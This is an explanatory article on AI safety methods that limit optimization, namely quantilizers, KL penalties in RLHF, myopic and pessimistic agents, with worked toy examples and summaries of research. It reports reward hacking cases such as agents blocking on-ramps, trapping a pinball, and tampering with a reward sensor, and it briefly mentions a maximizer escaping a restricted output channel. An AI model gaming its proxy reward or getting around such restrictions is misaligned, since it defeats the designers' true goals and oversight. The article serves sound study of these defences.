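# Safety from limited optimization and what it costs: quantilizers, KL penalties, myopic objectives and conservative agents

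## How limiting optimization can make a system safer, and what counts as its cost

Limited optimization is a family of AI safety methods that restrict how hard a system pursues its objective. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the better options instead of always choosing the best one. A KL penalty lowers a system's score for departing from behaviour that its designers already trust. A myopic objective counts only the reward of the current step, and a conservative agent chooses as if the worst possibility it cannot rule out were true. Each method has a setting that designers can tighten or loosen. A tighter setting usually makes the system safer but less useful, and in several cases one can express this tradeoff as a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety.

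### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The true reward is what the designers want from a system. They can seldom write it down in full or measure it for every action, so they have the system optimize an imperfect measure, called a proxy reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger population of human drivers. The true reward was the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and the proxy was average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. A system trained on average speed alone learned to block the highway on-ramps with its cars, which raised average speed because highway traffic moved freely while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under ordinary driving to about −57,380.

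That is reward hacking, a high score on the proxy through behaviour that is poor on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues define "poor" relative to a base policy. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, and the base policy is the reference behaviour, such as human demonstrations or a pretrained model. On their definition, a reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Older definitions set a stricter standard for proxies to avoid being hackable. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues that every non-trivial proxy has exploits, and Laidlaw and colleagues read the same work as exempting only proxies that equal the true reward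 up to scaling.

The underlying effect is commonly called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." An action can rank at the top of a proxy because it is good or because the proxy scores it too high, and stronger selection for the top picks more of the overrated actions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the mildest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings a fixed fraction of a point of true reward. That fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances, so it is one half when the variances are equal.

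Such noise wastes effort, but it never lowers the true reward. The true reward falls only when its relation to the proxy breaks down, which tends to happen in situations unlike those in the data. If longer answers were always better in the data used to train a proxy, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The blocked on-ramps are another example, because human drivers hardly ever stop there and ordinary driving gave no evidence about what happens when they do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of Goodhart's law and observes that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power, starting with the noise effect and ending with deliberate manipulation of the measure. Optimization power here means how far a system's choices move from the base policy toward high proxy reward.

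*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable system maximizing a fixed proxy over outcomes does worse than one that acts with no information, unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Random behaviour is safe in the paper's model because causing serious damage takes competence. This supports a case for limiting optimization even when nobody can say in advance what the damage would look like.

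### Measuring the distance from ordinary behaviour

Limiting optimization requires a way to measure it. Most of the methods measure it by comparing the new policy with the base policy. A toy version of the traffic problem, with invented numbers, shows how these measures work.

| Action | Probability under base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive normally | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
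| Space cars so that others can merge | 0.09 | 3 | 3 |
| Block the on-ramp | 0.01 | 4 | −5 |

The two rewards have a correlation of 0.29 under the base policy, so the proxy is legitimate in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. A system that maximizes the proxy blocks the ramp every time.

A q-quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, ranked by proxy reward. With q = 0.2, it keeps the top fifth of the probability, which includes all of the blocking (0.01), all of the spacing (0.09) and 0.10 from normal driving. Multiplying these by five so they sum to one gives 0.05 for blocking, 0.45 for spacing and 0.50 for normal driving.

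The likelihood ratio of an action says how many times more probable the action is under the new policy π than under the base policy π₀:

likelihood ratio of a = π(a) / π₀(a)

For blocking and for spacing the ratio is 5. For normal driving it is 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average logarithm of that ratio, with the average taken under the new policy:

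KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

Here the KL divergence is 0.5 · ln 5 + 0.5 · ln 0.56, or 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A KL budget is the largest KL divergence the designers allow.

Coverage is a property of the base policy: how much probability it already gives to the good answers one hopes to find. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it by the average likelihood ratio of a target policy g that one would like to match:

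C(g) = Σ g(a) · g(a) / π₀(a)

A small C means good coverage. If the target is to space the cars every time, C is 1 / 0.09, about 11. If human drivers did this only once in a thousand times, C would be 1,000, and a system that stayed near human driving would be unlikely to do it often.

These quantities are relatives. The Alignment Forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* places KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio in one family of distances, Rényi divergences, indexed by a number α:

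D_α(π ‖ π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ π(a) · ( π(a) / π₀(a) )^(α−1)

The formula gives KL divergence in the limit at α = 1, the logarithm of the average ratio that Huang and colleagues use at α = 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. For the quantilizer above, these values are 0.51, 1.02 and 1.61 nats. The order is always the same. KL divergence is the most lenient measure because averaging logarithms reduces the influence of a rare action whose probability has risen sharply.

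The method also depends on the measure of distance from the base policy. Suppose an agent maximizes its proxy reward minus a penalty on that distance. If the measure is KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each action's base probability by an exponential function of the action's proxy reward. If the measure is the largest likelihood ratio, the best policy is a quantilizer.

### Why one setting limits both harm and gain

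A cap on likelihood ratios applies to every action, so the designers need not know which actions are dangerous. With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as probable as under the base policy, so the expected value of any non-negative cost is also at most ten times as high. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, states this bound and says that such agents reduce "both the benefits and the risks" of very capable AI. The cap limits excellent plans as much as disastrous ones. If the base policy would propose a cure once in a million attempts, the quantilizer would propose it at most once in a hundred thousand.

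The loss of proxy reward follows from how the limits are defined. A KL budget defines a set of permitted policies, and a smaller budget permits only a subset of them, so the best available proxy score cannot rise as the budget shrinks. A myopic system optimizes a different objective. If it looks only one step ahead, it will not give up reward now to gain more later, which rules out both slow schemes to corrupt its own measurements and ordinary investment. Its total proxy reward cannot exceed that of a system that plans over the whole period, because that system by definition maximizes the total.

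In pessimistic methods, the adjustable setting is the range of possibilities the system accounts for. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. Accepting weaker correlations enlarges the set, so the worst score within it, which is the score the system can guarantee, falls or stays the same.

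Marklund and colleagues conclude that constraining capability also limits the value a system can produce, and they call the search for protection without that sacrifice an open problem. What makes the setting awkward to choose is that designers observe the proxy alone. *Embedded Agency* describes the quantilizer's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while it raises risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". In the toy problem it behaves like this:

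| q | Largest likelihood ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 1 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.51 | 2.05 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 3.10 | 2.20 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.35 | 3.20 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 (always blocks) | 100 | 4.61 | 4.00 | −5.00 |

### Three curves that go by the same name

The phrase "the tradeoff between safety and performance" may refer to any of three curves, and the table includes material on all three.

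The guarantee curve shows the tradeoff between proxy reward and a worst-case guarantee. In the table, it pairs the largest likelihood ratio with the expected proxy reward. Strengthening the guarantee either lowers proxy reward or leaves it unchanged. Designers can draw the curve without knowing the true reward. For quantilizers, the curve is also a frontier. A comment on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* summarizes Taylor's theorem: if we know only that the true cost has bounded expectation under the base policy, no other method gets more reward under the same limit on worst-case expected cost.

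The overoptimization curve plots true reward against distance from the base policy. In the table, true reward climbs from 1.12 to 2.20 and then drops to −5.00, and Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models. Overoptimization is the stretch past the peak, where true reward falls as proxy reward rises. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 tightens the limit, which lowers proxy reward by 0.90 but raises true reward by 7.20. The guarantee curve shows the same step as a pure loss. Raising q further, from 0.1 to 1, lowers both rewards.

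Marklund and colleagues prove that a useful middle setting exists in their model, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers convey, some combination of proxy and degree of constraint makes the system do better than uninformed behaviour. The theorem does not provide a way to find that combination. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, since a policy can move far in KL divergence without affecting either the proxy reward or the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

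The shortfall curve compares the restricted system with a well-aligned unrestricted one. In the toy problem, the unrestricted system spaces the cars every time and earns 3, so the best quantilizer falls short by 0.80. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained systems directly on the true reward, which nobody could do outside a simulator, so their experiments allow the same comparison. In the traffic problem, the system trained on the true reward scored about −930, and the best system with a penalty for leaving the base policy scored −1,150. The penalized system achieved about 84 percent of the possible improvement over ordinary driving. In a simulated pandemic, where the proxy left out the political cost of lockdown decisions, it achieved only about 21 percent. Both figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, since they use the penalty strength that turned out best on the true reward.

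The shortfall is similar to an alignment tax but is measured against a different baseline. The LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative, with "No Tax" and "Max Tax" as the extremes. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from development effort and delay, and suggests measuring lost performance by the extra compute needed to make up for it. If the aligned model must always generate two answers and keep the better one to catch up, the tax is 100 percent. Leike notes that the performance tax can also be negative. The penalized traffic system has a hugely negative tax relative to the system that blocked the on-ramps, but a positive tax relative to the system trained on the true reward.

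### Is the curve general or peculiar to this family?

The following sections examine whether every robust approach to alignment has an explicit tradeoff curve, or only methods that restrain the optimizer do.

One answer is that every robust method has such a curve, because every method acts on imperfect information about the true reward and must pass up some actions that would have turned out well. Huang and colleagues give this some support by proving that any algorithm working from a base policy and an imperfect reward model will, in some cases, do worse than a good policy by an amount that grows with the model's error.

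The other answer is that the curve arises when methods limit the optimizer and leave the proxy unchanged, so a method that corrects the proxy need not have one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a policy that fully optimizes the repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy, which rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

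## Quantilizers: sampling from the best fraction of ordinary actions

We start with quantilizers because their tradeoff curve follows from a few lines of algebra. Jessica Taylor proposed them in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which presented them as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. An agent that only has to meet a threshold may build a maximizer and hand over the task, since a maximizer would meet almost any threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this unless its base policy already gives doing so appreciable probability.

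### How a quantilizer chooses

As in the traffic example, a q-quantilizer keeps the top fraction q of the base policy's probability, ranked by proxy reward, and drops the rest. Each action that lies wholly above the cutoff gets the probability

π(a) = π₀(a) / q

The action on which the cutoff falls, such as normal driving when q = 0.2, gets whatever probability is left over.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base policy. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that chooses only among actions the base policy might take. An agent with too many actions to list can draw a large sample from the base policy, score each draw and pick at random from the top fraction q. Best-of-N, which always keeps the highest-scoring draw, roughly approximates this.

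### The bound and the frontier

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds its true reward. Taylor assumes that c(a) is never negative, so the proxy may overrate an action but never underrates one. The other assumption is that ordinary behaviour is tolerable: the average hidden cost under the base policy is some modest number k. A quantilizer gives no action more than 1/q times its base probability, so

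Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · c(a) = k/q

The expected true reward is therefore at least the expected proxy reward minus k/q.

Taylor's optimality theorem is that no other method earns more proxy reward under the same limit on cost. The proof starts by finding a policy's worst-case average cost. Suppose a policy makes one action, a*, t times as probable as the base policy does. The hidden cost could fall entirely on that action, with c(a*) = k/π₀(a*) and zero cost for every other action. The base policy's average cost would still be k, but the new policy's would be t·k. The worst case for any policy is therefore k times its largest likelihood ratio relative to the base policy.

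If the largest ratio is capped at t, a policy collects the most proxy reward by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next action, and so on until the probability runs out. This policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. The same reasoning works for every t, so moving q from 1 down toward 0 traces the whole frontier between proxy reward and guaranteed cost. A policy that takes an action the base policy never takes is not on this frontier, because that action could have any cost without changing k.

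A quantilizer's samples include the very top of the ranking, where the proxy is most suspect. Sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles would avoid the top, but that band also has a largest likelihood ratio of 10, so its worst-case harm is the same as for the top tenth, and its proxy reward is lower. Cutting off the top helps only if the designers know something more, for instance that the proxy's errors grow quickly toward the high end.

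Taylor's own suggestion for beating the frontier, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization, also relies on extra knowledge. The designers specify a restricted domain in which the agent must have little impact and let it optimize more freely elsewhere. To do this, they need to know where serious harm could arise, which the basic theorem does not require.

### A worked example

Suppose the base policy's actions have proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one action in a thousand carries a hidden loss of 1,000. The average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour is then k = 1. The top fraction q of the actions has an average proxy reward of 100 − 50q, so the guaranteed total is

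G(q) = 100 − 50q − 1/q

| q | Expected proxy reward | Worst-case hidden cost | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 50 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

The guarantee is highest where the two losses change at the same rate, at q = √(1/50), or about 0.14. Doubling or halving q from there lowers the guarantee by only a few points, but it falls steeply at much smaller values of q. At q = 0.02 the quantilizer guarantees no more than plain imitation, and at q = 0.01 the guarantee is slightly worse than doing nothing, if doing nothing is worth zero.

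The best q depends on k, which designers cannot observe. If ordinary behaviour had a hidden cost of 10 instead of 1, q = 0.14 would guarantee only about 22, while the best q, about 0.45, would guarantee 55. At k = 50 or more, the best choice is imitation. Full maximization never gives the best guarantee in this model when k is above zero, because the worst-case cost grows without limit as q shrinks and the proxy reward cannot pass 100.

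The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the bad actions are in the fraction sampled, such as the top tenth of the ranking at q = 0.1. If they were scattered evenly through the ranking, the expected hidden cost would be 1 at every q, and a smaller q would always be better. Actual proxies fall somewhere between these cases. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses the expected value of the true goal among options whose proxy score falls in the top fraction, which is also a quantilizer's average result. This value depends on whether the true goal or the proxy's error has the heavier tail, meaning more extreme values. If the true goal does, harder selection keeps helping. As the error's tail becomes heavier, selection first becomes useless and then harmful, with the expected value falling as the fraction shrinks.

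### When the proxy can also underrate an action

Taylor's result depends heavily on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tests this assumption with a framework called the robust reward problem. The true reward is the sum of the proxy reward and a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. The agent knows the proxy and has demonstrations from a human, whose behaviour serves as the base policy. All it knows about the hidden reward is that it averages at least −k over the demonstrations, because a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will still show it in the demonstrations. The aim is to find the policy with the highest guaranteed true reward across every hidden reward that fits these conditions. The best policy depends on how positive and how negative the hidden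 reward can be.

If it has an upper limit b, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee:

true reward ≥ expected proxy reward − k/q − b · (1 − q)/q

With b = 0 this is Taylor's bound. A positive b weakens the guarantee because the demonstrations can then contain large hidden losses offset by small hidden gains elsewhere, and a quantilizer may drop the gains and concentrate the losses. In the worked example, letting ordinary actions carry hidden gains of up to 5 cuts the guarantee at q = 0.1 from 85 to 40. The best q becomes about 0.35, which guarantees about 70.

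Quantilizing loses its advantage if hidden losses have a limit L but hidden gains have none. In the worst case, every action the quantilizer might choose has the full loss L, and a huge gain on an action it has dropped balances the average. The quantilizer then loses as much as a maximizer would and gets less proxy reward. Carey proves that the best guarantee comes from either full maximization or pure imitation. In the worked example, maximizing guarantees 100 − L and imitation guarantees 49, so maximizing is better whenever L is below 51.

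If hidden losses and gains can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the demonstrator has any guarantee. Every other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrator does and some other action less often. If the first action has a hidden loss and the second has a hidden gain that cancels it in the demonstrator's average, the new policy's true reward falls without limit as the loss and gain grow.

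So the case for a quantilizer depends on a judgment about how well the task fits Taylor's assumption. The assumption may hold fairly well for a narrow task in which the main danger is an unforeseen side effect. It probably does not hold for an agent acting freely in the world, because ordinary actions can have very good or very bad consequences through long chains of cause and effect. MIRI lists among the method's known weaknesses that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

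Carey also analyzes some rivals to quantilizers. Many algorithms add a reward for imitation to the proxy reward and choose the single action with the highest sum. When actions vary continuously, any single action has a base probability of zero, so an agent that always takes one particular action has an unbounded likelihood ratio and therefore no guarantee, even though its objective includes imitation.

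### Carey's experiments

To see how quantilizers behave in practice, Carey modified three standard reinforcement learning tasks so that the proxy and the true reward differ.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (a car in a valley) | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
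| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey ranked the human demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate those. He compared the resulting quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. Each quantilizer ran with five random seeds.

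The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks, but they clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. Larger values of q brought no substantial improvement over imitation in Hopper, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's methods section lists values of q only from 0.125 to 0.5, although the results go down to 0.01, so the stated range doesn't include the value that clearly beat imitation.

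The pattern of success does not match the theory either. A quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one task of the three whose hidden reward has an upper limit, since the penalty for trapping the ball can never be positive. Yet even the proxy score there showed no clear trend as q fell. Quantilizing did work in Hopper, which has no such limit, because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the top one percent of demonstrations by proxy reward were also better by true reward.

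Small samples may explain part of this. One percent of the Hopper demonstrations is 38 runs, but one percent of the pinball demonstrations is about four, which is very little data for training a network that plays from images. Carey names two other gaps between theory and practice: the agents learn only from samples of the demonstrator's behaviour, and the trained networks only approximate the quantilizer the theorem describes. The experiments are good evidence that a quantilizer avoids the maximizer's failures, but weak evidence that it performs better than imitating people. That better performance is the reason to accept any more risk than imitation carries.

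### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) reach a similar design from a different problem. Their agent moves between states and observes a reward in each one, but in some states the observed reward is wrong. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which states are corrupt.

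If any pattern of reward corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that high rewards are common, with at least half the states worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on. Even under these assumptions, ordinary reinforcement learning has regret close to the maximum of 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward also fails, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt and settles on one that looks good.

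Their quantilizer first visits every state. It then picks one at random from all states with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)N states pass that threshold and at most m of them are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − δ)N). Otherwise the agent earns at least δ per step. Its average true reward is therefore at least

δ · ( 1 − m / ((1 − δ)N) )

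A low threshold lets in mediocre states, and a high one leaves so few states that most of them are corrupt. The best threshold is 1 − √(m/N), which limits regret to 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06.

Randomizing helps here because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizer seeks out. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most inputs and slow on a few. Shuffling the input first protects against someone who deliberately supplies the slow ones, but it doesn't help if the inputs were already random. Likewise, a quantilizer doesn't help if the corrupt states are randomly distributed.

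They also ran a simulation on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and its softmax version chooses actions at random, favoring those with higher estimated value. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

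| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers did far better than the other agents in most cases, with little or no loss of observed reward, but their results varied widely from run to run. The threshold derived from the theorem for this grid, δ = 0.8, was the worst of the three when there was only one goal tile. A coin toss between the goal tile and the corrupt tile would have earned 0.45 on average, so the score of 0.05 is poor even by the method's own logic. The grid also violates the assumption that high rewards are common, since most tiles are worth 0.1.

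How much proxy reward an agent must give up to avoid an exploit depends on how far the exploit outscores intended play. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over, losing every race. Circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning, so a quantilizer could give up about 20 percent of the score and choose among many winning strategies. An agent that could seize control of its own reward signal might have to give up far more.

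### Everything depends on the base policy

Whether randomizing protects an agent depends on what it randomizes over. Everitt and colleagues describe a case with one good state and one corrupt state, where only one action leads to the good state and all the others lead to the corrupt one. Softmax agents spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state, and a quantilizer whose base policy chose actions uniformly at random would fail in the same way. Their quantilizer does better because it samples over states instead, so it is equally likely to choose either one.

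The bound multiplies the base policy's own risk, so the designers need a base policy they trust, and it is not obvious where to get one. A natural choice is a generative model trained on records of human behaviour and asked to act as a good person attempting the task. The model might instead imitate someone who only claims to be good. Asking for a person of exceptional ability makes the actions more useful but less like anything in the records, and the model might end up imitating an AI system that poses as such a person. A very accurate model of a single person may put nearly all its probability on one action, leaving the quantilizer little to choose among.

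A base policy can also be safe and nearly useless. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. A quantilizer built on that behaviour would need an extremely small q to do anything useful. Human behaviour covers useful actions far better, but it leaves out solutions that people would not find. The Alignment Forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a human does. When it tries to imitate a human filling in the grid, it usually gets the puzzle wrong. A quantilizer based on that imitation will probably fail too, even though the AI can solve the puzzle.

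Defenders of quantilizers accept this dependence on ordinary behaviour but argue that designers can study such behaviour and estimate how often it goes wrong, which they cannot do for a plan nobody has tried. If designers trust a policy and know nothing about the hidden cost, Taylor's theorem shows that they have no better option than quantilizing. This is a good reply for tasks that people can already do fairly well, where the top tenth or hundredth of human attempts would be enough. It has little force for the tasks that make very capable AI most attractive, because almost no human attempt at them would succeed.

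### Repeated choices

The bound covers a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes two choices separately, a particular pair of actions can become 1/q² times as probable as under the base policy. For T choices, the limit is 1/q^T. Even at a mild q = 0.5, a particular sequence of twenty actions can become about a million times as probable.

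The remedy is to quantilize whole plans, so that the agent selects once from complete sequences of actions. For example, an agent might name a number between 0 and 1 twice and earn the sum, with a base policy that picks both numbers uniformly at random. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q = 1/8, both numbers are above 0.875, the expected total is 1.875, and the agent is up to 64 times as likely as the base policy to pick a given pair. If it quantilizes the pair as a whole with q = 1/8, it samples from all pairs that sum to at least 1.5. The largest ratio is then 8, and the expected total falls to about 1.67.

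Quantilizing choices separately is acceptable if their hidden harms add up, because the total harm is then at most 1/q times the base policy's. But that assumption can fail badly. Suppose a trading system either buys or sells one share every minute, each with a base probability of one half. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as probable as normal, yet the system could write out any program, including a dangerous one. The example is contrived, but it shows that limiting how far each step departs from normal does not limit the harm the steps can do together.

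Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for quantilizing over whole sequences of actions, even though the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. The algorithm applies to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, when the number of states is finite. Kosoy concludes that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. This solves the computational problem where the designers can write down such a model, but performance still suffers because a single value of q must now cover the agent's whole course of action.

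### A maximizer with very few bits

Another objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a narrow output channel. On this view, a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer that can specify its strategy with only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant number of bits. That is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1, 10 bits for q = 0.001, and 20 bits for q = 0.000001.

The first half of the argument is that a quantilizer can match a maximizer that picks the best strategy it can describe in n bits. If random strategies follow short descriptions more often than long ones, that strategy makes up roughly a 2⁻ⁿ share of all strategies, so a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ will do at least as well. The second half is that the maximizer can match the quantilizer. In a fixed list of strategies drawn at random from the base policy, about one in every 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so one of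 these should appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. The maximizer can specify it by its position in the list, which takes about n bits. AI safety researchers had already considered controlling a powerful system by restricting its outputs and had mostly found the idea unsatisfactory. The objection is that if the two designs are equivalent, quantilizers are unsatisfactory too.

The equivalence holds for performance, but the safety of a few bits of selection depends on the options. Using two bits to choose among four plans written by ordinary people can do little harm beyond what those people might have done, while using twenty bits to choose among all short computer programs might produce something very dangerous. A quantilizer's options come from its base policy, so the objection mostly comes back to whether the base policy is trustworthy. The two designs may also differ internally.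 A maximizer behind a narrow channel still searches for the best result by any means, and it might find a way around the channel, for example by exploiting a flaw in the computer's memory. A system that samples from a model of human behaviour and scores the samples need not contain such a search.

Counting bits shows how much quantilizing limits an agent's performance. An agent that quantilizes a thousand-step plan with q = 0.001 has about ten bits of selection for the whole plan, or one hundredth of a bit per step on average. It can make a few decisions much better than a person would, or all of them very slightly better.

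### Building one at scale

Nobody has shown how to train a strong quantilizer for difficult tasks. *Quantilization*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Everitt and colleagues say much the same about the general version of their agent, which would have to estimate the value of every possible policy before choosing one.

Sampling is the obvious way to implement a quantilizer, and it works while q is fairly large. The agent must generate and score an average of 1/q actions to find one in the top fraction q, so finding one in the top millionth takes about a million draws. Language models have made sampling much easier than it was in 2015, since a pretrained model can serve as the base policy and a reward model can rank its answers. But for very small q, the system would have to search for good actions directly, and direct search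 does not automatically keep likelihood ratios within a cap.

Training a network to stay within the cap is difficult because the guarantee must hold for every possible hidden cost, and the designers cannot observe the real one. One proposal is to train a second network as an opponent that looks for cost functions on which the quantilizer does badly compared with the base policy. The two would improve together, but the guarantee would cover only the costs that the opponent can learn. Carey used a simpler option, training a network to imitate the best demonstrations. The imitation has to be very accurate, because a network that gives even a small probability to actions the demonstrators would never take has an unlimited likelihood ratio on those actions, and Taylor's bound no longer applies.

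## KL penalties in training language models

Developers have trained many language models with a KL penalty, which is much easier to implement than a quantilizer. KL divergence is an average over the new policy's answers, so developers can estimate it from the samples that training already produces. A quantilizer instead caps likelihood ratios, and the cap has to hold for every possible answer, including answers that never come up in training.

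KL penalties are usually applied to language models during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, the language model before reinforcement learning is the base policy, and a complete answer to a prompt is an action.

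### The penalized objective and its solution

The developers look for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(a) is the proxy reward of answer a, and β is a positive number that sets the price of leaving the base policy, in units of reward per nat. To find the best policy, define

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/β )

Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β · ln( π\*(a)/π₀(a) ) + β · ln Z. If we put this in place of r(a) in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

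J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the single best policy. It multiplies each answer's probability under the base policy by exp(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If one answer's proxy reward is β higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.7) times what it was under the base policy.

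Applied to the toy traffic problem, where blocking the on-ramp has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward, the formula gives these results:

| β | Probability of blocking | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.01 | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.09 | 1.52 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.53 | 2.09 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.410 | 2.17 | 3.23 | −0.46 |

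The quantilizer with q = 0.2 had almost the same KL divergence (0.51 nats) and proxy reward (2.05) as the penalized policy with β = 1. But it blocked the ramp only 5 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the penalized policy, and it earned a true reward of 1.60, while the penalized policy did slightly worse than ordinary driving. No value of β raised the true reward above about 1.19, whereas the best quantilizer reached 2.20. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above its cutoff by the same factor, but the KL penalty's exponential weighting raises the top-scoring action most, and in this problem that action is the harmful one. If the action with the highest proxy reward were the best one, exponential weighting would be the better choice, since no other policy with the same KL divergence earns more proxy reward.

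### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π\* as the posterior. In this interpretation, β sets how strongly each point of reward counts as evidence.

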